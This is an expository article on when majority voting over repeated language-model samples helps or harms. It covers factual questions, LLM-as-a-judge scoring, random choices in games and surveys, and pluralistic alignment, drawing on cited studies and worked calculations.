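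People often guess each outcome in proportion to its probability, even when they know that the outcomes are random. Psychologists call this probability matching. If the outcomes have probabilities $p_i$, matching is right with probability $\sum_i p_i^2$. Always guessing the most likely outcome is right with probability $\max_i p_i$, which is at least as high.

A model with accurate probabilities, sampled once, gives each answer as often as that answer is likely to be right. Voting over several samples makes it return the likelier answer more often. With a 70–30 split between two answers, a vote over three samples is right 61% of the time and a vote over 15 samples 68%, but accuracy can't exceed 70% however many samples are used. This reasoning applies only when each guess is scored separately as right or wrong, not when the user asked for the proportions themselves.

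### Condorcet's jury theorem

The classic mathematical argument for majority decisions comes from the Marquis de Condorcet in 1785. He considered a group voting on a question with two possible answers, one of them correct. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* gives the theorem's premises as competence and independence. Competence means that every voter has the same probability of being correct, and that it is above one half. Independence means that learning whether one voter is correct doesn't change the probability that another is. Under these premises, the majority is more likely to be correct in a larger group (counting only odd-sized groups, to avoid ties), and this probability approaches one as the group grows.

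Repeated samples from a model on one question satisfy independence better than human voters do. The model, prompt and temperature stay fixed, and each sample uses fresh random numbers and has the same chance of being correct. The competence premise may fail, however. If the model is right only 40% of the time on a yes-or-no question, taking more samples makes the majority more likely to be wrong. When there are many possible answers, a correct answer that appears in only 30% of samples can still win if the errors are scattered (*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI*, 2026).

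Across many questions, a model's samples are not independent. If one sample gets a question wrong, the question is probably hard for that model, so other samples are more likely to get it wrong too. Dietrich and List's *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence* describes the same problem in human groups. Condorcet's independence premise requires the truth to be the latest common cause of all the votes, but in courtrooms and many expert panels the latest common cause is a body of evidence that everyone has seen. Samples from one model share even more, including the prompt, the training data and any misconceptions the model has learned.

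In the example of the painter's birth date, single samples are right more than half the time. If Condorcet's theorem applied, a large vote would be right almost 100% of the time. Its accuracy instead approaches 70%, because in three out of ten cases like this one the records favour the wrong date, and every sample is then more likely to be wrong than right.

The Encyclopedia describes a later theorem that allows for misleading circumstances. The theorem assumes that voters are independent given the circumstances, and that their accuracy exceeds one half by any given amount at least as often as it falls short by the same amount. Larger groups are still more reliable, but their accuracy levels off at the share of circumstances in which voters are right more often than wrong, plus half the share in which they are right exactly half the time. For the painter, this correctly gives 70%.

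Voting can lower the overall score on a test that contains too many misleading questions. Suppose that half the questions in a yes-or-no test are easy, with each sample right 80% of the time, and half are misleading, with each sample right 45% of the time. One sample scores 62.5% on average. A vote over three samples scores 66%, over 15 samples 67% and over 101 samples 58%, and the score approaches 50% as more samples are added. It rises at first because a few samples are enough to get nearly all the easy questions right, then falls because larger votes get more of the misleading ones wrong. Chen and colleagues (2024) found that accuracy can rise and then fall like this as the number of calls to a model grows. *Reasoning in Token Economies* (2024), which models the distribution of accuracy across questions, concludes that voting brings consistent gains only if that distribution peaks above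 one half.

Dependence also changes how likely the majority is to be right for a given lead in the vote. Sasahara, Naito and Fujie (2026), in *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers*, calculate that the majority of 14 independent advisers, each right 70% of the time, is correct with probability 0.938. If the vote splits 8 to 6, the probability drops to 0.845, because six votes on each side cancel and the remaining two give odds of $(0.7/0.3)^2$, or about 5.4 to 1.

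The same formula gives an absurd result for the painter. If 100 samples split 70 to 30, the lead is 40 votes, and the formula puts the odds in favour of 1612 at more than 500 trillion to one. The real odds are still seven to three, because extra samples add no new records. They only measure the model's reading of the existing records more precisely.

Even so, 1612 remains the best guess. Dependence between samples limits how often the vote is right without giving a reason to return something else. Ai, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Majority Voting*, prove a result that makes this more general. If voters are independent given the correct answer, and each picks it from $K$ options with probability $x$, the most accurate possible rule gives each vote the weight

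$$\log \frac{x(K-1)}{1-x}$$

Voters with the same accuracy get the same weight, so a plain majority vote is the best rule if they do better than random guessing. If they do worse, the weights are negative and the least popular option is the best choice. Ai and colleagues give repeated sampling from one model as an example. This example doesn't quite fit their assumption that votes are independent given the correct answer alone, because the samples are independent only given the question. But the plain vote has proved hard to beat in practice.

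*Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (Althoubi, 2026) compared plain majority voting with alternatives such as confidence weighting in 280 combinations of method, test and model. After a statistical correction for the many comparisons, no alternative was better. Weighted votes gave the same answer as the plain vote 98.5% of the time.

When the majority vote is wrong, the samples often don't include the correct answer. *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?* tested three open reasoning models on 150 competition problems. A vote over 16 samples was right in 78.4% of cases. When the vote was wrong, the correct answer appeared among the samples only 43% of the time, so even a perfect judge choosing among them couldn't have corrected the rest. Eight further attempts by the same model rarely agreed on a different answer. Programs written by the model did better.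 Replacing the vote only when at least six of eight programs agreed corrected 2.59 wrong answers per 100 cases and made no right answers wrong.

### When voting harms most problems

On questions near the limit of a model's ability, the most common answer is often wrong. In *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, Bahuguna (2026) measured how often voting does harm on such questions. The study tested two small models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3-8B, on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, chemistry and physics. Bahuguna drew at least 64 samples per question from each model at a temperature of 0.7 and compared the accuracy of a 64-sample vote with that of a single sample.

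Voting lowered accuracy on 56.6% of the questions for Qwen and 65.7% for Llama. Bahuguna formed the hypothesis on 47 of the questions and registered it before analysing the other 151, where the shares were 60.3% for Qwen and 65.6% for Llama. But voting raised average accuracy over all 198 questions, from 34.2% to 36.9% for Qwen and from 27.3% to 31.3% for Llama.

These results are compatible because a large vote pushes accuracy on each question towards 0% or 100%. If a single sample is right 20% of the time, the vote loses about 20 percentage points on that question when the correct answer isn't the mode and gains about 80 when it is. Many modest losses can therefore occur alongside fewer, larger gains. Qwen's vote was right on about 37% of the questions. On nearly all the others, single samples were sometimes right, and the vote lost that accuracy on most of them. The largest loss on one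 question was 47 points, and a few questions gained as much as 66.

For someone who has one hard question and doesn't know which kind it is, voting is still the better choice because it improves accuracy slightly on average, although Qwen's average didn't improve on the 151 registered questions. Knowing when not to vote would help more. Using the correct answers to choose the best number of samples for each question would have raised Qwen's accuracy to 48.6%. That figure overstates the achievable gain because the choices were made and scored on the same samples, and Bahuguna estimates that an improvement of 10 to 12 points over a single sample is realistic.

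An obvious way to judge whether the most common answer is right is to check how many samples agree on it. Bahuguna tested a rule that draws eight samples, returns their most common answer if at least six agree, and otherwise takes a vote over 64. Accuracy was 36.8% for Qwen and 31.2% for Llama, practically the same as voting over 64 samples every time. None of the 22 settings tested did meaningfully better.

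One reason is that the rule returns the most common answer in both cases, and when six of eight samples agree, a vote over 64 will usually pick the same answer. So the rule saves samples (Qwen needed about 40 per question) but is unlikely to avoid a wrong answer when it is the most common one.

Agreement was also a poor guide to whether the most common answer was correct:

| Share of samples giving the most common answer | Correct, Qwen | Correct, Llama |
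|---|---|---|
| 25% to under 50% | 33.9% of 56 questions | 30.4% of 79 questions |
| 50% to under 75% | 27.7% of 83 questions | 33.3% of 84 questions |
| 75% or more | 52.5% of 59 questions | 28.6% of 35 questions |

Qwen's high-agreement answers were somewhat more accurate than its other answers but still wrong almost half the time. Llama's high-agreement answers were no more accurate than its others. The last figure is 10 questions out of 35, so it is too uncertain to show that strong agreement was a bad sign.

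A model with a firm misconception can repeat a wrong answer as consistently as a model that knows the answer repeats the right one, and the wrong options in GPQA are written to be plausible. This explains how agreement between samples can mislead, but not why it carried so little information for Llama, a question Bahuguna leaves open.

The probabilities of single tokens were no better at separating right from wrong samples for the same question. In a new run with Qwen, Bahuguna looked at samples that disagreed with the most common answer. In the median case, the model gave the letter it chose odds of at least about 780 million to one over the nearest alternative. The model had already written its reasoning by then, and the choice of letter seems to have followed from it.

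Both models are small and lack the extended reasoning of newer ones, and Llama was barely above the 25% expected from random guessing. Leading models get many more of these questions right, so their most frequent answer is wrong less often. But reasoning doesn't make the remaining errors easier to outvote. Althoubi switched a reasoning mode on and off in the same models and found that, in all ten comparisons, reasoning made two wrong answers to a question more likely to match. Reasoning also left far fewer questions on which the choice between differing answers mattered, so the matching errors did less damage.

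Leading models can also give wrong answers consistently. Bahuguna cites Zhang and colleagues (2026), who asked GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 financial questions in several wordings. The models got about 90% right, but 60% of their errors were answers they repeated across at least 80% of the wordings.

### Scores from model judges

Developers often ask one language model to rate another's output, a practice known as LLM-as-a-judge. The rating is a number on a scale, so the most common score among the samples may not be the best one to use.

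Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, gave four judge models pairs of responses for which people had already chosen the better one. In one version of the test, the judge scored each response from 1 to 9, and the higher score won. The researchers used either the judge's most probable score or the mean of its score distribution. The mean agreed better with the human choice in 92 of 120 comparisons across judges, test sets and ways of asking.

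"Mode" here means the judge's single most probable score, not the result of a vote. A large vote would return the same score if the judge gave a score without reasoning first. If the judge writes out its reasoning first, a vote can return a different score, because the study followed only one chain of reasoning and each vote would come from its own.

The mean beat the mode, the most probable score, largely because it produces fewer ties. A tie earned half a point in the test. On the main test set, the modes tied on 17% of pairs for GPT-4o and 35% for Llama-3.1-8B. The mean picked the right response on 72% of those pairs for GPT-4o and 69% for Llama. That accounts for about 3.7 points of the mean's 4.0-point lead for GPT-4o, and 6.7 points of its 7.1-point lead for Llama.

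These results are consistent with the argument for returning the mode. The judge's choice between two responses is either right or wrong, so that argument favours a vote on which response is better, not a separate vote on each score. Suppose the judge gives response A a score of 7 with probability 0.6 and 9 with probability 0.4, and response B a score of 7 with probability 0.6 and 5 with probability 0.4. Voting on each score separately would most likely produce a tie at 7. If we draw a score for each response and compare them, A wins 64% of the time, B never wins, and the rest are ties. Wang, Zhang and Choi tested a method equivalent to a very large vote on which response is better. It scored 87.8% with GPT-4o and 78.9% with Llama, almost the same as the mean's 88.0% and 79.3%.

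The mean's advantage was smaller when the judge wrote out its reasoning before scoring. GPT-4o's scores then had a much narrower spread, because they all followed from one line of argument. Averaging the scores from several chains of reasoning might restore some of the advantage.

*JudgeMoE* (Liu, James and colleagues, 2026) also found that the mean score usually tracked human ratings better than the most probable score did. The best way to combine several judges depended on the task and the judges.

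In *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Subasic, Levert and colleagues (2026) asked each judge the same question in five wordings, at a temperature close to zero. Rewording the question changed the scores far more than repeating the same prompt did. Voting over repeated samples of one prompt can't remove this effect, because every sample shares the same wording.

The researchers then compared several ways of combining the five scores on three sets of texts that people had also rated. The table gives each method's correlation with the human ratings, where 1 is a perfect linear match.

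| Rule | Upheld | Topical-Chat | LLM-Arena |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most common score | 0.47 | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| Average score | 0.54 | 0.55 | 0.54 |
| Most common score, only if more than half agree | 0.63 | 0.62 | 0.55 |
| The same, with the average used for the other items | 0.61 | 0.51 | 0.52 |

Averaging beat the plain vote on all three sets, as it did in the earlier study. In theory, this should happen when the probabilities are accurate, because the mean is the single number that correlates best with the true score.

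The rule that requires more than half of the wordings to agree did best, but it discards every item on which they don't. If the five scores are 4, 4, 4, 2 and 5, it returns 4. If they are 1, 2, 4, 4 and 5, it returns nothing, whereas a plain vote returns 4 and averaging gives 3.2. Whenever the stricter rule returns a score, a plain vote returns the same one, so the stricter rule's whole advantage, such as the rise from 0.47 to 0.63 on Upheld, comes from leaving items out. These are the items on which the wordings disagreed most, and they may well be the hardest to rate.

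The last rule in the table allows a fairer comparison with averaging because it covers the same items, using the average where the wordings don't agree. It beat plain averaging on Upheld but did worse on the other two sets, so requiring agreement didn't consistently help once every item counted.

Discarding items without a majority score can still be sensible if people are available to rate them, but there may be many. Across the rating-scale tasks Subasic and colleagues examined, at least three of the five wordings agreed on a score in only 58.7% of cases.

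## Choices that are meant to be random

People want random choices mainly to carry out a stated probability, as when a tax office decides to audit 10% of returns, or to be unpredictable, as when a goalkeeper faces a penalty taker who is looking for a habit. Both purposes require the right proportions over many choices and no pattern from one choice to the next.

Suppose a model selects each tax return with a probability of 10%, and a program takes a majority vote over 15 sampled decisions on each return. The vote then selects about one return in 30,000. The table shows how often an option wins a two-option vote, depending on how often it was supposed to come up.

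| Intended share | Vote over 3 samples | Vote over 9 samples | Vote over 15 samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 33.3% | 25.9% | 14.5% | 8.8% |
| 25% | 15.6% | 4.9% | 1.7% |
| 10% | 2.8% | 0.09% | 0.003% |

### Matching pennies

Game theorists use a game called matching pennies to explain why a player might want to choose at random. Two players each secretly turn a coin to heads or tails, then reveal them together. The first player wins 1 from the second if the coins match and loses 1 to the second if they differ.

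Suppose a model plays second and chooses heads with probability $p$. An opponent who plays heads wins 1 with probability $p$ and loses 1 with probability $1-p$, for an average gain of $2p - 1$. An opponent who plays tails gains $1 - 2p$ on average. If the opponent knows $p$, the better of the two is worth

$$|2p - 1|$$

per round. This is zero only when $p$ is one half. A rule that assigns a probability to each move is called a mixed strategy, and the 50–50 mix is the only one that an informed opponent can't exploit. The opponent may know the probabilities, but not how the coin will land in the next round.

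A majority vote over an odd number of samples leaves an exact 50–50 mix unchanged but enlarges any bias. If the model chooses between two options 55–45, an opponent who knows the split gains an average of 0.10 per round. A vote over 15 samples turns the split into about 65–35 and raises the gain to 0.31. With 101 samples, the split is about 84–16 and the gain is 0.69.

The vote also makes the bias easier to discover. An opponent who doesn't know which side is favoured can find out by watching which comes up more often. Identifying the favoured side with 95% reliability takes about 270 rounds when the split is 55–45, but only five when it is 84–16.

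With three equally likely moves, as in rock-paper-scissors, the way the program breaks ties also affects how often each move is played. Three samples all differ with probability 2/9. If the program then picks the first move in alphabetical order, a model that samples the moves evenly ends up playing paper 48% of the time and each of the other moves 26%. An opponent who always plays scissors gains 0.22 per round on average. Breaking ties at random avoids this.

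Many games call for an uneven mix, and there a vote does damage even if the model's choices have exactly the right probabilities. Here is one version of matching pennies with unequal prizes:

| | Column plays Left | Column plays Right |
|---|---|---|
| Row plays Top | Row gets $40, Column $10 | Row gets $10, Column $20 |
| Row plays Bottom | Row gets $10, Column $20 | Row gets $20, Column $10 |

Column must stop Row from profiting by always playing Top in the hope of $40. If Column plays Left with probability $q$, Row earns an average of $40q + 10(1-q)$ dollars from Top and $10q + 20(1-q)$ from Bottom. These are equal when $q$ is 25%, so Row then can't gain by favoring either one. In the game's equilibrium, where neither player can do better by changing strategy alone, Column plays Left 25% of the time and Row plays Top half the time. Row earns $17.50 on average and Column $15.

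Now suppose Column takes a vote over 15 samples, each with the correct 25% chance of Left. The vote returns Left only 1.7% of the time. Row's best reply is to play Bottom every time, which raises Row's average to $19.83 and cuts Column's to $10.17.

### Six models that know the odds

These calculations assume that a model can choose randomly with the right probabilities. Most current models can't, at least without help. The experiments showing this measured single draws, so the vote figures below are calculations.

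In *Do Language Models Mix?*, Foster (2026) gave six models a task with no opponent and no prizes. The prompt named two letters and told the model to choose one with a stated probability and otherwise choose the other. Foster used nine probabilities, from 1/100 to 99/100, and began a new conversation for each choice. The letters and their order varied so that a bias toward one letter or toward the first item listed would average out. The three commercial models each made 120 choices per probability, and the three models with downloadable weights each made 480.

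With reasoning on, the models nearly always chose the likelier letter. The error in the table is the average gap, in percentage points, between that letter's stated probability and how often the model chose it.

| Model | Times it chose the less likely letter, no tool | Error, no tool | Error with a random-number tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0 of 960 | 16.8 | 2.1 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 6 of 960 | 18.7 | 2.7 |
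| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0 of 960 | 15.5 | 3.0 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0 of 3,840 | 17.6 | 0.9 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 0 of 3,840 | 18.4 | 1.4 |
| Nemotron 3.5 Lightning | 46 of 3,840 | 18.7 | 1.0 |

A model that always chose the likelier letter but was perfectly fair at 50–50 would have an error of 15.4 points, so nearly all of the differences in the third column come from the 50–50 case. In that case, for example, 84% of GPT-6 Luna's choices were the letter with the stated probability. Gemini's 51% is close to fair only because it combines 35% when that letter came first in the prompt with 67% when it came second.

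Reasoning made the choices less random. Qwen3.8's error was 9.1 points when it answered at once and 18.4 when it reasoned first. Gemma 4 did no better by answering at once, and still chose the likelier letter in all 23,040 of its answers to unequal odds, across six temperatures. Without reasoning, Nemotron favoured whichever letter's probability the prompt stated, and chose that letter 56% of the time even when the stated probability was 1/100.

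The reasoning often included an imaginary coin toss or dice roll. A keyword search found the result of a toss or roll stated in 82% of Nemotron's replies and 65% of Gemma 4's, but the final letter was still almost always the more likely one.

A vote can do further harm only where the model's answers are still partly random. When Qwen3.8 answered immediately and the stated probability of a letter was one third, it chose that letter about 31% of the time. A majority vote over 15 such answers would return it about 6% of the time.

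Foster also tried showing the models their earlier choices, in sequences of ten. This brought most models' totals closer to 50–50, but they did this by switching letters nearly every time, so an opponent could predict most choices from the one before. All 48 of Gemma 4's sequences contained exactly five of each letter, which would happen in only about a quarter of sequences of ten fair coin tosses.

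### Playing against an opponent

The same models then played the game with unequal prizes, in both roles and with several sizes of top prize. Row should play Top half the time regardless of the top prize's size, because Row's mix has to balance Column's payoffs, which don't change. With reasoning on and a top prize eight times the base prize, the models played Top in 95% to 99.7% of replies. In an earlier laboratory experiment, 96% of people also played Top.

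The models often worked out the right mix of actions but didn't use it. Foster read a sample of replies from three models in which the reasoning computed the equilibrium and then justified a single action. In one reply, Gemma 4 wrote that it should be tossing a coin, then continued, "But since I have to pick one".

Claude Haiku 5.5 came closer as Column. When the top prize was four times the base prize, it played Left 19.4% of the time; the correct rate was 25%. Pairs of replies to the same prompt agreed 69% of the time, about what independent choices at that rate would give, so the variation did not come from changing the letters. If someone took a 15-sample vote on this prompt to make Haiku's play more reliable, the majority would be Left well under 1% of the time.

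*Failure to Mix* (Yang and Zhang, 2025) also found that models can work out the right probabilities but fail to follow them. When eight models were asked to answer "1" with a given probability, each switched abruptly from nearly always answering "0" to nearly always answering "1" as that probability passed 50%. In another test, five models had to assign an ambiguous piece of genetic data to one of two genes. All five worked out that they should choose the first gene 40% of the time, but they almost never chose it.

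### Describing a distribution without drawing from it

Jang and colleagues compared models' ability to draw one answer from a distribution with their ability to write the distribution down. Most of their tests used GPT-4o. When they asked it for a 70–30 split, it gave the same answer all 200 times. When they swapped the two probabilities, it gave only the other answer. On a target with half the probability on 1 and half on 5, it correctly avoided 2, 3 and 4, but answered 1 every time.

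Raising the temperature doesn't help because the model's scores for the top two answers are too far apart. When asked for a 70–30 split, the model gave them scores that differed by 14.75, which means odds of about 2.5 million to one. Without any instruction about probabilities, the gap was only 6.5, so asking for the split made its choice less random. Getting a 70–30 split from the larger gap would require a temperature of about 17. OpenAI's service allows at most 2, where the odds would still be about 1,600 to one.

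Jang and colleagues tried eight ways of asking GPT-4o for one draw at a time from five target distributions. Some prompts told the model about its bias, and others gave examples or asked for reasoning. With all eight, the average total variation distance from the target was at least 0.43. The average distance was 0.03 both when they asked for a list of 20 draws at once and when they asked for a set of probabilities and had an outside program draw from it.

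One of the failed prompts used a standard method for random draws. The model had to think of a number between 0 and 1 and, for a 70–30 split, answer A if the number was below 0.7 and B otherwise. It applied the rule correctly in all 200 replies, but its numbers ranged only from 0.23 to 0.65, so it always answered A.

The list of 20 draws had the right proportions but wasn't random either. The model put the items in nearly the same order every time, so a program that took the first item from each list would not get a random draw. Similarly, *Large Language Models Are Bad Dice Players* (2026) attributes models' apparent skill at producing batches of random numbers to their access to the earlier numbers in the batch.

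Most of these prompts gave the target probabilities, so the model only had to repeat them. The gap between 0.03 and 0.43 therefore overstates how well the model can estimate a distribution. Opinion surveys are a harder test because the model has to estimate the distribution itself.

### The survey test

Some researchers use language models as stand-ins for survey respondents. They describe a person by traits such as age, education and party, and ask the model to answer as that person would. They repeat this for many personas and tally the answers. The aim is distributional pluralism, which means that the model gives each answer about as often as the surveyed population would.

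Jang and colleagues did this with GPT-4o on 100 questions from the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation. Each question had five possible answers, and the program ran each question with 100 personas. The average distance from the real results was 0.46, compared with 0.22 when the researchers asked the model once per question for the percentages, with no personas.

Repeated calls showed that much of the variety was missing. The researchers asked each of 100 pairs of a persona and a question 50 times, and for 57 pairs the answer was always the same. A persona with six attributes represents everyone who shares them, and those people disagree, so its answers should vary even though a single real respondent's might not. Voting over several answers from each persona would leave those 57 pairs unchanged and remove variety from many of the others.

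When Jang and colleagues copied the personas' attributes from people who had answered each question, the distance was 0.48, no better than before, so a poor choice of personas doesn't explain the failure. The description still did better than the personas on the 25 questions where it was least accurate, with a distance of 0.34 compared with 0.49, so its advantage wasn't limited to subjects the model knew well.

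For simulations that need an answer from each person, the researchers varied the order of the options, the wording and the position of the persona in the prompt. This reduced the distance from 0.46 to 0.36 with the same number of calls. The improvement came from making each persona's answers more varied, so taking a majority vote across the prompt versions for each persona would tend to undo it.

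### Where the randomness goes

Training a model to follow instructions seems to remove much of its ability to draw at random. Jang and colleagues tested OLMo-2, whose developers released a copy after each stage of training. The average distance between sampled answers and five target distributions was 0.236 for the original text-prediction model and 0.321 after training on example answers. It rose to 0.411 after training on preferences between answers, and to 0.442 after reinforcement learning on answers that a program can check.

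Extra training on code didn't have this effect. A version of Qwen2.5 with a great deal of it had a distance of 0.168, slightly better than the original's 0.203, while the instruction-trained version had 0.540. Some of that gap comes from the prompts, because the original models got three worked examples and the instruction-trained ones got none. With identical prompts, the distance still rose from 0.198 to 0.459 as the researchers moved the model's weights step by step from the original to the instruction-trained version.

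*3, 7, 14, 17, 42* (2026) supports this with a different task, choosing a number from a range. In all 15 pairs of models that could be compared, the instruction-trained version chose less evenly than the original.

Voting does the most harm to the models that are best at making random choices. When Jang and colleagues asked for a random number from 1 to 100, Claude Sonnet 4.5 picked 47 all 200 times, whereas GPT-5.4 gave 59 different numbers and the most common came up only 11% of the time. In one test of a 70–30 split, GPT-5.4 chose the likelier answer 77% of the time. A vote over 15 of those answers would return it 99% of the time, raising the distance from the target from 0.07 to 0.29.

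The number of options also matters. *Evaluating Stochastic Collapse and Implicit Bias in Multimodal Large Language Models* reports that most models chose four-digit PINs almost uniformly. With 10,000 nearly equally likely options, 15 samples will contain a repeat only about 1% of the time, so a vote with random tie-breaking would do little harm to the randomness.

Even the format of the answer can affect a choice. Programs that count votes often ask for answers in JSON, a data format that software can read easily. In *Structured Output Collapses Answer Diversity Across 44 Language Models*, Parikh (2026) asked 44 models to pick any word. "Serendipity" made up 41% of the answers in plain text and 64% in JSON. The format mainly changed how often different models agreed. Across all 31 prompts, each model's own answers were almost as varied in JSON as in plain text, so the format may change which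 answer wins a vote without making a model's samples much more uniform.

### Getting the randomness from outside

The simplest remedy is to give the model a source of random numbers. In Foster's experiment, the models had a tool that returned a number between 0 and 1, and they decided whether to call it and how to turn the number into a letter. In the task with stated probabilities, they called it almost every time and usually chose the named letter if the number was below the stated probability. This essentially solved the problem, as their errors fell to between 0.9 and 3.0 points, close to those of a perfect random chooser. Such a chooser would show an average error of about 2.5 points over the small number of choices the commercial models made, and about 1.3 points over the larger number the other models made.

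The tool was less effective in the game, where the prompt didn't tell the model to randomise. Gemma 4 used it in 98% of decisions when the prizes were symmetric but in only 7% when one prize was larger. Foster estimated how much an opponent could gain by studying each model's past choices. The gain was 16% to 56% of the opponent's equilibrium payoff without the tool. With the tool, it fell to 4% to 14% for four models and was not clearly different from zero for Haiku and Luna.

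*The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs* (2026) points out that tools have drawbacks too. A model that needs many random choices in a row has to use computation for each one. If it writes its own code, it may also set a fixed seed (the starting value from which a program generates its random numbers), as programmers often do to make results repeatable. But if every sample runs the same code with the same seed, every sample gets the same number. The vote would then be unanimous, and the count wouldn't show that the choice wasn't random.

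Another method uses outside randomness without asking the model to convert a number into an answer. Xiao, Zenn and colleagues (2025), in *Flipping Against All Odds*, had a program toss a fair coin and show the model the result, 0 or 1. The model then accepted the result or rejected it, in which case the program tossed again. For 30% of accepted results to be 1, the model should accept every 0 and accept each 1 with probability 3/7. With Llama-3.1-70B, the method reduced the average error from about 20 percentage points to 6.

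The coin supplies part of the randomness, but the model still has to make a random decision, and a majority vote would distort that decision too. If the model accepted a 1 with exactly the right probability, but the program took a vote over 15 such decisions each time, the final share of 1s would be 22% instead of 30%.

### Voting on the mix or on the draw

A random choice involves deciding on the probabilities and then making a draw. The probabilities can have a correct answer, such as 25% for Left in the game with a $40 prize, and voting may help to find it, but the draw itself has no correct result.

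A program can therefore sample the model's stated probabilities several times, take a majority vote on them, and use an ordinary random-number generator to draw one action. Foster's reading of Haiku's replies suggests this could work. Of 20 replies in the role of Column, 17 gave the correct equilibrium mix, even though every reply then ended with a single action. If 85% is Haiku's usual rate, a vote over five stated mixes would find the correct one at least 97% of the time, and the random-number generator would then pick Left with the right probability.

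Drawing at random before voting brings the problem back, even with a good tool. Suppose that each of 15 samples works out the mix, gets its own random number and returns a letter, and the program then takes a vote on the letters. Even if every sample does this correctly, an option with a 25% probability wins the vote only 1.7% of the time. Over Foster's nine stated probabilities, such a vote would have an average error of 13.1 points, not much better than the models had without any tool.

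A vote on letters can still work if the program draws one random number and shows it to every sample, and each sample applies the rule to it. Nearly all the samples should then return the same letter, and the vote corrects the occasional error. The letter varies between decisions because the program draws a new number for each one.

None of these studies tested a vote on the mix or a shared random number. In a vote on the mix, the program would also have to treat 24% and 25% as the same answer. If most samples wrongly have Column playing Left half the time, the random draw will pick Left half the time.

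## Preferences of one person and of a population

One person choosing among a few options usually has a favourite, and a vote over a model's guesses may help to identify it. A population has no single favourite, so the effect of a vote depends on whether the program counts several answers for one person or pools answers for many people.

### Three kinds of pluralism

Developers commonly train language models towards what people prefer on average. Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, argue that this treats the differences between people as noise, and they define three ways a model could represent them. Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, illustrate the three ways with an imaginary city considering more car-free streets. Half of the residents want a broad expansion (option A), 30% want an expansion with exemptions (option B), and 20%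 want to keep things as they are (option C).

Under Overton pluralism, the model's response covers every reasonable answer, so here it would present all three options. Sorensen and colleagues count an answer as reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if a significant part of the population agrees with it. The name comes from political science, where the Overton window is the range of ideas the public finds acceptable.

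Under steerable pluralism, the model answers faithfully from the perspective the prompt specifies. If the prompt puts access for people with limited mobility first, the model should argue from that priority. Under distributional pluralism, the model's answers over many samples should match the distribution of preferences in a population. If 50% of the population prefers A, 30% prefers B and 20% prefers C, the model should give each answer at about those rates.

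Preference-conditioned output, which a model produces when a prompt tells it whose preferences or trade-offs to follow, belongs under steerable pluralism. Suppose a prompt gives clean air a weight of 0.7 and travel time a weight of 0.3. Option A scores 9 for air and 3 for travel time, so its weighted total is 7.2. Option C scores 2 and 8, so its total is 3.8. A is then the correct recommendation, and a sample that recommends C is a mistake. Sorensen and colleagues propose tests that change the weights and check whether the model's choice changes to match.

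A vote can remove mistakes of this kind. But voting would defeat the purpose of an Overton-pluralistic response, because a program would first have to reduce the response to a single option.

Even a model that gives balanced answers may take a side when it judges other answers. In *Arbiters of Ambivalence*, Radharapu, Revel and colleagues (2025) tested five models on questions that divide people, such as whether live music is more enjoyable than recorded music. The models were fairly neutral when they answered directly and had the option to call the matter debatable. They took a side much more often when they judged two opposing answers, although the prompt allowed a tie. In an early trial without an explicit neutral option, GPT-4o often picked a side even when answering directly. A vote can return "debatable" only if samples give that answer, which depends partly on the prompt.

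### One vote per user, or one vote for everyone

Suppose the city offers an app that recommends one of the three options to each resident. For simplicity, assume the residents form three groups and everyone in a group wants the same option. When the prompt names the user's group, the model recommends the option that group wants 80% of the time and each of the other two 10% of the time.

If the app takes five samples for a user, there is a 94.2% chance that at least three give the user's preferred option. That option can also win a random tie-break when the samples split 2–2–1, which adds 1.9 percentage points. A five-sample vote within a group therefore gives users their preferred option 96.1% of the time.

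Now suppose the prompt doesn't name the group. The model's answers might then have the same overall mix as before, which is also what the app would get by picking a group at random for each sample, in proportion to the group's size. The share of answers for A would be

$$0.5 \times 0.8 + 0.3 \times 0.1 + 0.2 \times 0.1 = 0.45$$

and the shares for B and C would be 0.31 and 0.24. A single draw suits a user only if it happens to match that user's group, which it does for about 37% of users (0.5 × 0.45 + 0.3 × 0.31 + 0.2 × 0.24).

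| What the app does | A | B | C | Users who get their preferred option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names the group, one sample | 45% | 31% | 24% | 80% |
| Names the group, five-sample vote | 49% | 30% | 21% | 96% |
| Leaves the group out, one sample | 45% | 31% | 24% | 37% |
| Leaves the group out, three-sample vote | 49% | 30% | 21% | 38% |
| Leaves the group out, five-sample vote | 53% | 28% | 18% | 39% |
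| Leaves the group out, 101-sample vote | 94% | 5% | under 1% | 49% |
| Leaves the group out, unlimited samples | 100% | 0% | 0% | 50% |

When the model isn't told a user's group, voting raises the average match by moving recommendations from the smaller groups' preferred options to A. Moving one percentage point of recommendations from C to A satisfies another 0.5% of users and disappoints 0.2%, a net gain of 0.3 percentage points. Moving one from B to A gains 0.2 points. The gain is largest when every user gets A, but then the half of users who prefer B or C never get the option they want.

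If the city must choose one policy for everybody, A satisfies the most people. An app that can give each user a different answer should find out which group the user belongs to. One sample drawn with that information suits 80% of users, whereas without it no number of samples can suit more than 50%.

The table also shows that a model can reproduce a population's proportions without giving most of its members answers that suit them. A five-sample vote with the group named and a three-sample vote without it both return about 49% A, 30% B and 21% C, which almost exactly matches the city's real preferences. But the vote with the group named suits 96% of users, while the vote without it suits 38%.

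The three-sample vote comes so close to the true 50/30/20 split by coincidence. The model's errors flattened that split to 45/31/24, and a vote over three samples sharpens it by about the right amount. A vote over five overshoots slightly. A programmer would need to know the true proportions to choose the right number of samples, and could then use those proportions directly.

As on factual questions, voting within a group makes results worse if the model's most common answer is wrong. If users want C, but the model recommends A to them 50% of the time, C 40% and B 10%, a vote over 101 samples reduces their chance of getting C from 40% to about 14%.

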